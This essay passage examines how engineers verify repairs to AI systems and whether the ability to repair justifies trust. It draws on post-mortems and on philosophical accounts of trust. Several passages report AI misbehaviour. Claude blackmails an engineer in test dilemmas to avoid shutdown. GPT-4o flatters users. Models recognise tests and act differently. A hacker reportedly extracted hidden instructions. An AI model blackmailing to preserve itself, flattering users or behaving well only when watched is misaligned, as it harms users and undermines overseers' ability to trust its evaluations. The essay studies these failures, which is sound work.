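One worry is that researchers would abandon work that has no immediate use. Orgad and colleagues accept that such work can matter a great deal. In 2021 Geva and colleagues proposed that some layers of a language model act as a memory of keys and values. They recommended no particular action, but ROME later built on the idea. It is also hard to know what engineers would have done without a given finding. Comparing with simpler methods is still the best available way to judge this, and would have exposed several of the failures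 described here much earlier.

### When an edit carries over to new inputs

Many of these disappointments come from drawing a stronger conclusion than the evidence allows. *Position* sorts such conclusions with a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a model's activations predict whether it will refuse a harmful request. This association doesn't show that changing the activations would change the answer. If engineers change them and refusals increase, they have found an effect, but only for the kinds of prompt they tried. If they find the change that would have stopped one successful attack, they need further assumptions to conclude that it would stop others.

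Causal theory also says what those assumptions are. Divide the inputs into types, and let e(z) be the average effect of an edit on inputs of type z. If P*(z) is the share of each type in the new setting, then

effect in the new setting = sum over all types of P*(z) × e(z)

Take the imagined fracture classifier whose units for a hospital tag also respond to metal plates. Suppose that switching off these units raises accuracy by 10 percentage points for ordinary wrists and lowers it by 30 points for wrists with plates. At a hospital where 5% of the patients have plates, the edit gains

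0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 30 = 8 points

At a surgical clinic where 40% have them, the edit loses 6 points, since 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. An engineer who had measured both effects could predict this loss before the clinic used the classifier, but not if she knew only that the edit had gained 8 points at the hospital.

The formula works only if the edit has the same effect on each type of input in both places, which might not be true if the clinic's X-ray machine produces different contrast. The engineer must also have tested every type that matters. If no test image showed a metal plate, the engineer cannot calculate the edit's effect on images that do.

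With language models, it is often unclear what the types are. *Position* gives the example of sentiment and topic. If every cheerful text in the tests is about sport and every gloomy one is about finance, a direction that seems to control sentiment may instead control topic. Adding a few cheerful texts about finance could reveal the mistake, but adding more texts of the same two kinds would not.

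## Checking repairs, with cases from deployed systems

Several corrections that researchers tried on small models looked good until someone counted the cases they had made worse. Verification has to show both that the failure is gone and that nothing else broke, and a change can meet one requirement without the other. For example, a fracture classifier altered to report a fracture in every X-ray would never miss one, but it would be useless.

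To check a repair, engineers need to test the system on the kind of inputs that used to cause the failure. They also need to test whatever the system did well before, in case the repair broke something else, but nobody can list everything a language model did well.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose in one of every 10,000 medical conversations. Its developer retrains it, runs 1,000 new conversations and finds no mistakes. If the retraining had changed nothing, the chance of such a clean result would still have been

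(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so the test is hardly any evidence of a repair.

In general, if a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

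p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to the chatbot:

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of a clean run if the fault is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

The developer needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure to rule out that the chatbot is as bad as before. To show that it has become ten times safer, she needs 300,000. If a single failure turns up, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and she needs some 47,000 conversations instead of 30,000 to rule out that the chatbot is as bad as before.

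The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Thirty questions, each reworded a thousand times, are closer to 30 independent trials than to 30,000.

A good diagnosis can greatly reduce the testing needed to check a repair. Suppose the developer discovers that the dangerous doses occur only when a user gives a weight in pounds, and in half of those conversations. She can then test only those. If the fault were still there, five in a row would go well only about 3% of the time. CrowdStrike's engineers were in an even better position, because they knew which value in which field would crash the program. But the five conversations only show that the fault she diagnosed is gone. She would still need the large test to find out whether some of the dangerous doses had another cause.

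### Small losses

The usual way to look for side effects is to compare a model's scores on a set of questions before and after the change. Suppose it answers 80% of them correctly. If each version gets n different questions, chance alone typically moves the difference between the scores by about

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / n)

With 500 questions this is 2.5 percentage points, so a real loss of 3 points can easily go unnoticed. Engineers need about 2,800 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that loss by the usual statistical standard, and about 39,000 for a loss of 0.8 points. Giving both versions the same questions reduces these numbers, because hard questions then count equally against both.

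The questions also cover only the abilities that somebody thought of testing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a broader test in which different models continue a fixed set of real conversations from the same point, with identifying details removed. For agents, a separate language model simulates the responses of their tools. Some failures are too rare to appear even in these tests, so OpenAI also has AI agents search for them by altering tasks and watching how a model reacts. Any new failure they find can become a permanent test for later models.

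### Removing a symptom or a cause

A repair may pass its tests because it removed the cause, or because it removed only the form in which people had noticed the failure. OpenAI had an odd example in 2026, when its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. The habit was associated with a "Nerdy" personality that the company offered in ChatGPT, and with a reward signal in training that favoured such words. As OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* recounts, the company retired the personality in March, and the goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Then they increased again in GPT-5.5, which had never had the Nerdy personality. A search of that model's training examples turned up many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics too. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

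Retiring the personality had removed the main occasion for the habit, but the habit was still in the training data. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered the data. The relapse was easy to see because the company was counting words like "goblin" in its models' real output, which is far easier than counting lies.

The same thing can happen with more serious faults. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to correct one in Claude Sonnet 4. The tests placed the model in fictional dilemmas where, for example, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Across three such tests, it misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs.

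The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model had behaved well, and trained it on them. This lowered the rate only to 15%. They then had the model discuss its ethical reasons in the training examples, which lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%. The repair succeeded on these tests, but a separate automated audit for bad behaviour in other situations did not show a matching improvement.

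In another set of training examples, the user, not the model, faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave advice. This set had only 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), about 1/28 the size of the largest set of imitation dilemmas, but training on it did as well on the original tests. The resulting model also had the best overall result in the audit.

This makes training on test-like cases worse than a merely incomplete repair, because a low score afterwards no longer indicates much about how the model behaves elsewhere, and the engineers lose one way of noticing the fault. Kutasov and colleagues still consider such training sensible for a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting round a model's rules. But they regard the blackmail as a sign of a much broader failure, which such training would probably leave in place.

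They also looked for the broader failure, and came to favour the explanation that the safety training had covered too few situations. Nearly all of it had consisted of ordinary chats, so when the model had tools and had to act by itself, it fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including stories about villainous AIs. They had also considered that Anthropic's rewards might have encouraged bad behaviour by accident, or that the model might have learned it from training meant to improve its other abilities. The explanation they favoured fits the finding that the model misbehaved more when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. It also fits the findings that fictional stories about well-behaved AIs improved the model's behaviour, and that adding descriptions of tools to the safety training helped a little, although the tools were of no use for the tasks.

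Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) suggests that the difficulty persists at Anthropic. Lindsey, who works on the company's interpretability team, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Repairs can generalise well, however. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods largely preserved the models' general abilities and also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audit conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did less well on the same benchmarks. People already knew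 how to measure these failures, and the agents needed those measures to tell whether they were making progress. Anthropic had no such list of the other situations in which Claude might misbehave.

### ChatGPT starts to flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

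OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update despite this problem. Its tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the term for this kind of flattery, and OpenAI decided to rely on the test results rather than the testers' impressions.

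After the release, OpenAI spent two days watching early use and users' feedback. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

OpenAI took about three days to recognise the failure and start reversing it, but finding the cause was slower. On 2 May it published what it called an early assessment. The update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Since people tend to like agreement, this may have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI could have tested this explanation by repeating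 the training without the thumbs-up signal to see whether the flattery disappeared, but it reported no such experiment.

An outsider also tried to diagnose the fault. According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the model's hidden instructions and compared them with those in use after the rollback. Inferring the cause from this comparison is risky because OpenAI had changed the instructions on the Sunday night, so a difference between the two versions could be part of the remedy and unrelated to the cause.

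The earlier version needed less checking than a new repair would have, because people had already been using it for weeks. But OpenAI had not systematically measured sycophancy in that version either, and its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. The rollback therefore removed any sycophancy the update had added but left any that was already there. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and allow behavioural problems to block a release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, also promised changes to training.

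OpenAI does not report using explanation methods. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire fairly argued that the company's process had given it little insight into what it was changing inside the model. OpenAI could withdraw the update without such insight, but doing so removed improvements such as fresher data along with the flattery.

### Three bugs and one complaint

In early August 2025 users began to report that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. At first the company could not distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. They kept coming, and in late August it opened an investigation, which uncovered three separate faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

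| Fault | Began | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | Worse answers to 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour | New routing rules from 4 September |
| A wrong setting on servers that use Google's chips | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Old setting restored on 2 September |
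| New code for choosing the next word triggered a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The most probable word sometimes dropped out | Old code restored on 4 and 12 September, then a new method |

The first fault lasted for 30 days before engineers began to correct it. Early on, it would have lowered a benchmark score by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request had led to a wrong answer. Detecting a loss that small takes tens of thousands of questions. The actual loss would have been smaller, because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. But the fault was very noticeable to some users, because the system tended to keep sending the same person to the same wrong server.

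On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the misrouting much more common. Complaints rose sharply, but nobody immediately connected them with the change. The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The three faults had different symptoms on different hardware, so together they looked like random deterioration.

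The compiler bug is the most instructive case for checking repairs. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word and then picks a word. In December 2024 engineers found that their program occasionally dropped the most probable word, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to inconsistent rounding. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so two parts of the program could identify different words as the most probable. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to remove this inconsistency, and took out the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

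The engineers had dealt with one cause, but the program also used a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable words, which returned completely wrong results in certain configurations. The workaround had hidden this error for months without anyone knowing. Even after the engineers suspected the bug, it was hard to isolate because it could disappear when they switched on their debugging tools. They eventually wrote a short piece of code that gave the right result on an ordinary processor and the wrong one on Google's chips. They then switched to an exact method, which turned out to be only slightly slower.

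The short piece of code is also a test for this fault that anyone can repeat. Anthropic added a check for the stray characters in new releases. It couldn't reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, so it withdrew the new code there as a precaution. If a fault never appears in testing, a clean test after a change can't show that the change removed it.

On 12 September Anthropic announced that it had found the root causes and applied a fix for each. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, shows that it kept monitoring for five more days before declaring the matter resolved. It also developed evaluations that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one, and decided to run tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers. The model seemed to users to be getting stupider, but the fault was in ordinary code rather than the weights, and the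 company fixed it by debugging, without using explanation methods.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic began investigating in early March 2026, but at first neither its staff's own use of the tool nor its tests reproduced the problem. The problem again had three causes, which affected different people at different times.

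On 4 March Anthropic had lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from "high" to "medium" to make the tool faster. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users quickly found the tool less intelligent, and Anthropic changed the setting back on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. The next cause was a programming error released on 26 March. After a user had been away for a while, the tool was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but it kept doing so at every turn. Anthropic corrected this on 10 April.

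The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction limiting the model to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final response. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation Anthropic ran a broader set of ablations, tests that remove one element at a time and measure the difference. These showed a 3% drop in quality for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A test with a few hundred questions would probably miss a loss of this size.

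The three causes lasted for about five weeks, two weeks and four days, respectively. The ablations also helped verify the last correction in advance, since they had already shown how the models performed without the instruction. Customers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code, had no trouble. This suggested that the fault was in the software around the models rather than in the weights, so engineers had little reason to look at activations.

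### The label that Google removed

In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos, an app that sorts pictures by what they show, had labelled photographs of him and a friend, both Black, as gorillas. After he complained publicly, Google apologised within hours and soon stopped the app from using the label at all.

Wired tested Google Photos in 2018 and found that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys returned nothing, even in a collection that contained photos of them. When the New York Times ran a similar test in 2023, the app still could not find a gorilla.

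Removing the label was a lasting workaround, but it didn't improve the network's ability to tell the two apart. Anyone who used the same network with the label restored might have received the same insulting result. The company didn't need an explanation method, because it could delete the label without knowing why the network misapplied it.

The workaround is easy to verify without 30,000 clean trials, because a program that never uses a label cannot use it wrongly. But it also prevents people from searching for their own pictures of gorillas. To bring the label back responsibly, Google would have to show that the mistake had become extremely rare. To be confident of fewer than one such error in ten million photographs of people, it would need to test about 30 million of them without an error. Most users would gain little from the label, so Google's decision to leave it out is understandable,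 but as a result the public never learned whether the fault had been repaired.

### Incidents at a large provider

Companies mostly write post-mortems about failures that the public has already noticed. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a much larger sample, Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. These records include hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as the one that provides OpenAI's models to businesses.

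People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of these incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. The monitors for generative AI also had a higher rate of false alarms, 11.0% compared with 3.8%. This is partly because the services were new, with nearly half still in development or preview. But many monitors were also adapted from ones built for other software, which detect failed requests and long delays well but not fluent wrong answers, since these cause neither problem.

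For a smaller set of severe incidents, the researchers classified how engineers had ended each one:

| How the incident ended | Share |
|---|---|
| Improvised measures, such as blocking one user | 22.4% |
| The service recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Return to an earlier version or configuration | 15.2% |
| Change to the configuration | 13.0% |
| Change to the infrastructure, such as more servers | 12.1% |
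| Action by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Change to the code | 7.6% |

Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but changes to code ended only 7.6%. Engineers on call have to restore the service quickly, and writing and releasing new code takes time. Even so, ending an incident took 1.7 times as long on average as in other cloud services. The 7.6% covers only code changes that ended an incident, so in many cases a proper repair may have followed later.

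One reason is that the same symptom can have many causes. A model may produce gibberish because of a worn-out chip, a wrong setting or an error in the surrounding code. The study sorts root causes into infrastructure, configuration, code, misuse by customers and mistakes by operators. None of these categories covers faults learned in training, although 14.5% of the severe incidents involved invalid output. Perhaps such faults seldom count as incidents, because a model that has always been unreliable about drug doses doesn't suddenly get worse. The records also end more than a year before the GPT-4o update. Still, given these records, it seems sensible to check the hardware and settings when a model suddenly gets worse, before searching its activations for the cause.

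### When the model may recognise the test

Explanation methods have been used more before a model's release, when developers need to know whether they can trust a clean test result. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on a test of misbehaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Lindsey's team steered the model's activations away from the recognition that it was being tested, to see how it behaved without that cue. A simpler reason to distrust the score was that Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, like one other released model, on imitation dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike those dilemmas.

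Developers can also look for signs that a model has identified a test without mentioning it in its output. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's activations in words, and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have carried much of the information in the activations. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model had classed its situation as a test but did not mention it. The training does not reward descriptions for being true, but the researchers confirmed these findings by other methods.

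Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. OpenAI found that models that often reason about a test's purpose respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave inaccurate failure rates.

Tracing a fault to its source can help repair it. In September 2026 Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models with their training data and code, reported that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in one of them to individual training examples. Goodfire then tested targeted corrections and checked that the model kept the broader abilities it had gained from the same stage of training. OpenAI would have needed something close to this to remove the flattery from its GPT-4o update and keep the rest. Outsiders could not have attempted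 it because they had neither the model's weights nor its training data.

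## Whether the ability to repair justifies trust

Most people who depend on an AI system will never repair one. When a fracture classifier analyzes a patient's X-ray, neither the patient nor the radiologist has access to its weights. Both still have to decide how much to rely on it, and it may matter to them whether anyone can correct the classifier when it goes wrong.

### Reliance, trust and warranted trust

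The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in 1986, as Kearns (2022) recounts in *Contextual Trust*. A person feels betrayed when a friend they trusted tells their secret, but disappointed when a lamp they relied on fails. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill or commitment. A program has no goodwill, so many philosophers think people can rely on AI but can't trust it. Others use a less demanding notion of trust. C. Thi Nguyen, for example, describes it as an unquestioning attitude, which people can have towards things as well as each other.

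Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing being trusted. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification, and her patients very likely trusted her.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, 2020) uses a notion that suits machines better, called contractual trust. A user has contractual trust in a model if they believe it will meet the terms of a particular contract, whether explicit or implicit. For example, a hospital might trust a classifier to find 95% of fractures in adults without trusting it at all with children. This trust is warranted if the user has it because the model can meet those terms.

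Trust can be justified, meaning that it rests on good reasons, without being warranted. Suppose a radiologist trusts a classifier after reading a careful trial, but the trial tested an older version, and the new one happens to be just as good. Her trust is justified and her belief is true, but she would have trusted the new version even if it were terrible, so her trust is not warranted. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, argue that trust in AI should ideally be both justified and warranted.

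### Trusting a system because someone can explain it

Many people think they need to understand a system before they can trust it. The philosopher Warren von Eschenbach (2021) defends a version of this view in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, arguing that transparency is necessary for trust.

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, disagree. Like Alex London, who wrote about aspirin and lithium, they point out that people trust paracetamol without fully understanding how it works. They also imagine a simple program that allocates donated organs by fair and accepted criteria, but lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood this program would trust it less. The example shows that understanding a system is not sufficient for trusting it, but also that understanding is worth having because it can help people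 recognize a system that doesn't deserve their trust.

Sometimes people can't get an explanation even if everybody is honest and tries hard. Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) make this point mathematically in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*. In their model the explainer knows N concepts, all linked to each other, and the listener already has K of them, but not the one that needs explaining. The explainer tries one concept after another until one turns out to be familiar to the listener, and then builds a bridge from it to the new idea. The expected number of attempts is

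N / (K + 1)

With 1,000 concepts, of which the listener knows 9, it takes 100 attempts on average. If the listener knows 99, it takes 10.

They may also reasonably give up too early, because neither knows how many concepts they share. Suppose there are ten concepts to try, and they think it equally likely that they share five of them or none. The first attempt has a 25% chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that they share none, so the chance falls to 19% on the second attempt and 11% on the third. If an attempt is worth the effort only when its chance of success is at least 15%, they should stop after two failures. But if they do share five concepts, they will fail twice in a row, and so give up too early, 22% of the time.

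Truong and colleagues conclude that people may then have to trust the AI. They call trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who accepts a result without understanding it can't adapt it to a new situation. They also worry that people will trust language models because of explanations that sound good but are spurious. Their result shows that an explanation may be unavailable, but not that trust is then justified. A doctor who gets no explanation can instead refuse to use the system, or test it on old cases whose answers she knows.

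### Trusting a system because of its record

The philosopher Juan Durán has developed the best-known alternative to explanation, which he calls computational reliabilism. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are usually true. They don't have to know how the algorithm works, but they need evidence from outside it that it is reliable. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) lists four sources of such evidence for computer simulations: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful uses, and expert knowledge.

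A good test score does not by itself justify trusting an algorithm. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to recognise criminals by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had learned something real about the photographs. Durán still thinks nobody should believe its classifications, because whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network had no connection to what scholars know about crime. He asks for three kinds of evidence: technical performance, a sound connection to the science of the subject, and acceptance by communities that have debated and tested the results.

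A system can also be reliable in one place but not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, makes a bolder claim about what people need: being able to run a model at will is both necessary and sufficient for trust. Shen describes a ladder of access. At the bottom, people don't know that the model exists. One level up, they know about it but can run it only in a limited way. Next they can run it on any data they like, and at the top they can also see how it works inside. Whether a model deserves trust is a question about its future behaviour, which Shen writes as

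P(the model keeps the contract | evidence about its behaviour)

Being able to run the model on any data is enough to collect this evidence, without looking inside it. Running the model is also necessary, because inspection alone becomes unreliable as programs get more complicated, which is why programmers test code even after reading it carefully.

Shen qualifies both halves of the claim. Running a model is sufficient only with enough evidence, which can take enormous effort to collect, and it is necessary only for "many real problems", because people can judge a very simple model by inspection alone. Running a model may also be insufficient because testers have to think of the right inputs. An engineer who has never suspected that a hospital's tag affects the result won't test for it. A language model may also behave well because it recognises the test. Shen's ladder has no level for changing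 the model. A hospital with unlimited use of the classifier might establish that it misses fractures in small children, but be able only to work around the problem.

### The argument from repair

There may be another reason to trust an opaque system, which is that people can catch its failures and correct them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any AI system in wide use will meet cases that its tests missed, and it will fail in some of them.
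2. The harm from such a failure depends on how soon people notice it and stop it.
3. The less harm people can expect from a system, the more reason they have to rely on it.
4. Neither an explanation of the system nor its past accuracy tells people how soon someone will notice and stop the next failure.

The ability to correct failures is therefore a reason for trust that explanations and past accuracy don't supply.

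A simple formula shows how much this ability can matter. Let n be the number of new faults that appear in a year, h the harm that each one does per day, and t the number of days until someone corrects it. Let k be the harm that each fault does before anybody could possibly react. Then the expected harm in a year is

H = n × (k + h × t)

Imagine that company A tests its classifier very thoroughly but is slow to correct it, while company B tests less and corrects faults quickly. In both cases h is 1:

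| | New faults a year | Days to correct each | Harm if k = 0 | Harm if k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 1 | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Company B | 4 | 5 | 20 | 220 |

If faults cause no harm before people can react, a hospital should prefer company B, even though its classifier has four times as many faults. If each fault immediately causes as much harm as 50 ordinary days of failure, the hospital should prefer company A.

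### Does the argument hold?

Tests of language models and medical classifiers miss some problems. Shen gives the example of early medical models that did well on one hospital's data, which led people to conclude wrongly that they would do well at another. Narrow programs can be an exception, because engineers can sometimes rule out a failure for every possible input, as CrowdStrike's engineers did after their repair.

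The speed of correction determines the amount of harm only when harm builds up over time. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients overdoses because of bugs in its software. Correcting the software could protect later patients but did nothing for those already injured. For failures like this, people have to prevent the fault or limit what the machine can do.

People who are able to correct a failure may also not do so in time. Shen blames the fatal crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 on overreliance on automation, because the pilots kept using the autopilot after an altimeter had failed. In the formula, t has to be the time people actually take, including the time to notice the failure, and not the time they would need if they were paying attention.

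Being good at repairs could also make a company careless. If company B expects to correct everything later, it may test less, and n will rise. In the table, if k is 0, company B could have up to 20 new faults a year before it did as much harm as company A. If k is 50, it does more harm from the third fault on.

The ability to repair a system gives people more reason to rely on it, but not necessarily enough. If a classifier develops a new fault every day, a hospital should buy a different one, even if engineers correct each fault within hours. Trust also doesn't always require the ability to repair. Nobody can repair paracetamol, but doctors can stop prescribing it. When a system has a long record and conditions are stable, the ability to stop using it may be all the control people need.

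The claim that past accuracy leaves out the speed of correction is the most doubtful of the four. It is true of tests run before release. But suppose both companies' classifiers have been in use for a year, and company A's has been faulty for 100 days and company B's for 20. Company B's has the better record in service, and that record already reflects how quickly each company made its repairs. Durán also mentions maintenance in his definition of a reliable algorithm, and says that an algorithm becomes unreliable if its failures persist. A reliabilist could therefore treat the ability to repair as one more sign of reliability.

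This reply succeeds for old systems in stable conditions. But a new system has no record in service, and an old record may be weak evidence about a model that the company has just retrained. In those cases, the ability to repair is a separate reason for trust, because people can test it before the next real failure. A company could have one team plant a fault in a copy of the classifier, then measure how long another team takes to find and correct it, much as in the auditing games for language models. The result would depend on how closely the planted fault resembled real ones, but it would provide evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet, which neither an explanation nor a score on familiar cases does.

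So the argument supports only a weaker conclusion. The ability to repair a system is a further reason to rely on it if the system is already fairly reliable, its failures do most of their harm gradually, and someone is likely to notice them. This ability can't replace reliability, and people who claim to have it need their own record of successful repairs.

### If trust means not checking

Ferrario and Loi's account of trust creates a different problem, because they hold that to trust something is to rely on it with little or no monitoring. On this account, a doctor who studies an AI system's errors, concludes that it is reliable and therefore stops checking its outputs trusts it fully. A more careful doctor may have the same opinion of the system but keep checking, and so trust it less. An enthusiast who stops checking because the system is pleasant to use also trusts it, but without justification.

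On this account, a team that constantly watches a classifier and is ready to correct it doesn't trust it. The argument from repair would then justify what looks like a lack of trust.

Being able to intervene is different from constantly monitoring, but someone or something still has to notice a failure before anyone can correct it. Monitoring comes in degrees, as Ferrario and Loi accept. A hospital that can count on quick repairs might review a sample of the classifier's answers every week instead of having a radiologist check each one. It would then trust the classifier more than it did before, though not completely.

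Ferrario and Loi also consider whether explanation methods support trust by helping engineers debug a system. They reply that this support is only indirect. After the debugging, a doctor has reason to trust the system because it is more reliable, regardless of how the engineers improved it. The same reasoning applies to any repair already made, but not to the ability to make further repairs, because no test of the current system can measure the benefit of correcting a fault that nobody has found.

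### Trusting the people who check

The person who trusts and the person who monitors don't have to be the same. Ferrario and Loi suggest that patients should ask whether to trust the AI and its user together, which they call an AI-user dyad. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI about whether a skin lesion is cancer. The AI is more accurate on average than doctors with this dermatologist's experience, so it would be unwise simply to ignore it. But an explanation method shows that the AI's answer depended mostly on parts of the image far from the lesion, and the dermatologist overrules it. The patient can trust the pair more because the doctor does not fully trust the AI. (As the experiments with heatmaps showed, doctors may not always read such an explanation correctly.)

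Von Eschenbach reaches a similar position with a different argument. Although he thinks trust requires transparency, he considers current methods too limited to make these systems clear to most people. He finds it more fruitful to recognise that an AI is part of a larger system of people and institutions, and to make that system more trustworthy. Babic and colleagues likewise attribute trust in medicines to the trials and regulators behind them. If people generally believed that the American drug regulator had no interest in patients' safety, its approval wouldn't lead them to trust a drug.

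This is a good reply to the problem about monitoring. A patient can rely on a hospital without checking anything, because the hospital checks the classifier and the company corrects it. The ability to repair then justifies trust in the institution and, through it, in the classifier.

But the patient now needs a reason to trust the institution. Alemi's patients presumably assumed that somebody had checked her qualifications. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that institutions can abuse trust and that their credibility may be exaggerated. The most useful evidence would be a record of how long earlier faults lasted and whether the institution reported them honestly. OpenAI and Anthropic both published how long their 2025 faults lasted, but the public can't easily tell what they left out. Ferrario and Loi expect a similar gap in medicine. It is hard to collect data on how well a particular doctor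 works with an AI, and patients are unlikely to see the data, partly because a bad result would embarrass the doctor and the hospital.

More supervision could fill the gap, but it might also reduce trust. Ferrario and Loi recall the philosopher Onora O'Neill's warning, in her 2002 Reith Lectures, that ever tighter controls can harm the trust they are meant to restore, because imposing controls shows a lack of trust. They leave open whether auditing doctors and their AI systems would be compatible with a high level of public trust. Less trust seems preferable to trust that nobody has checked, at least where mistakes can injure people.

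### People use forecasts they can adjust

People may trust an algorithm for reasons that don't justify trusting it. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), the legal scholars Sunstein and Gaffe include a desire for agency among the reasons people avoid algorithms that outperform them. If they are right, people should be more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have some control over it.

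*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. In the first study, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a mathematics test. They earned more money for better predictions, and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model. The researchers told everyone that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among participants who could not change the model's forecasts, only 32% chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could change 10 of the 20 forecasts as much as they liked.

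The second study, with 816 people, varied the size of the adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Letting people adjust a forecast by 10 percentiles rather than 2 made no detectable difference. But a change of 2 percentiles can hardly correct a forecast that is wrong by 17.5, and participants limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. They seem to have wanted some control more than to correct mistakes.

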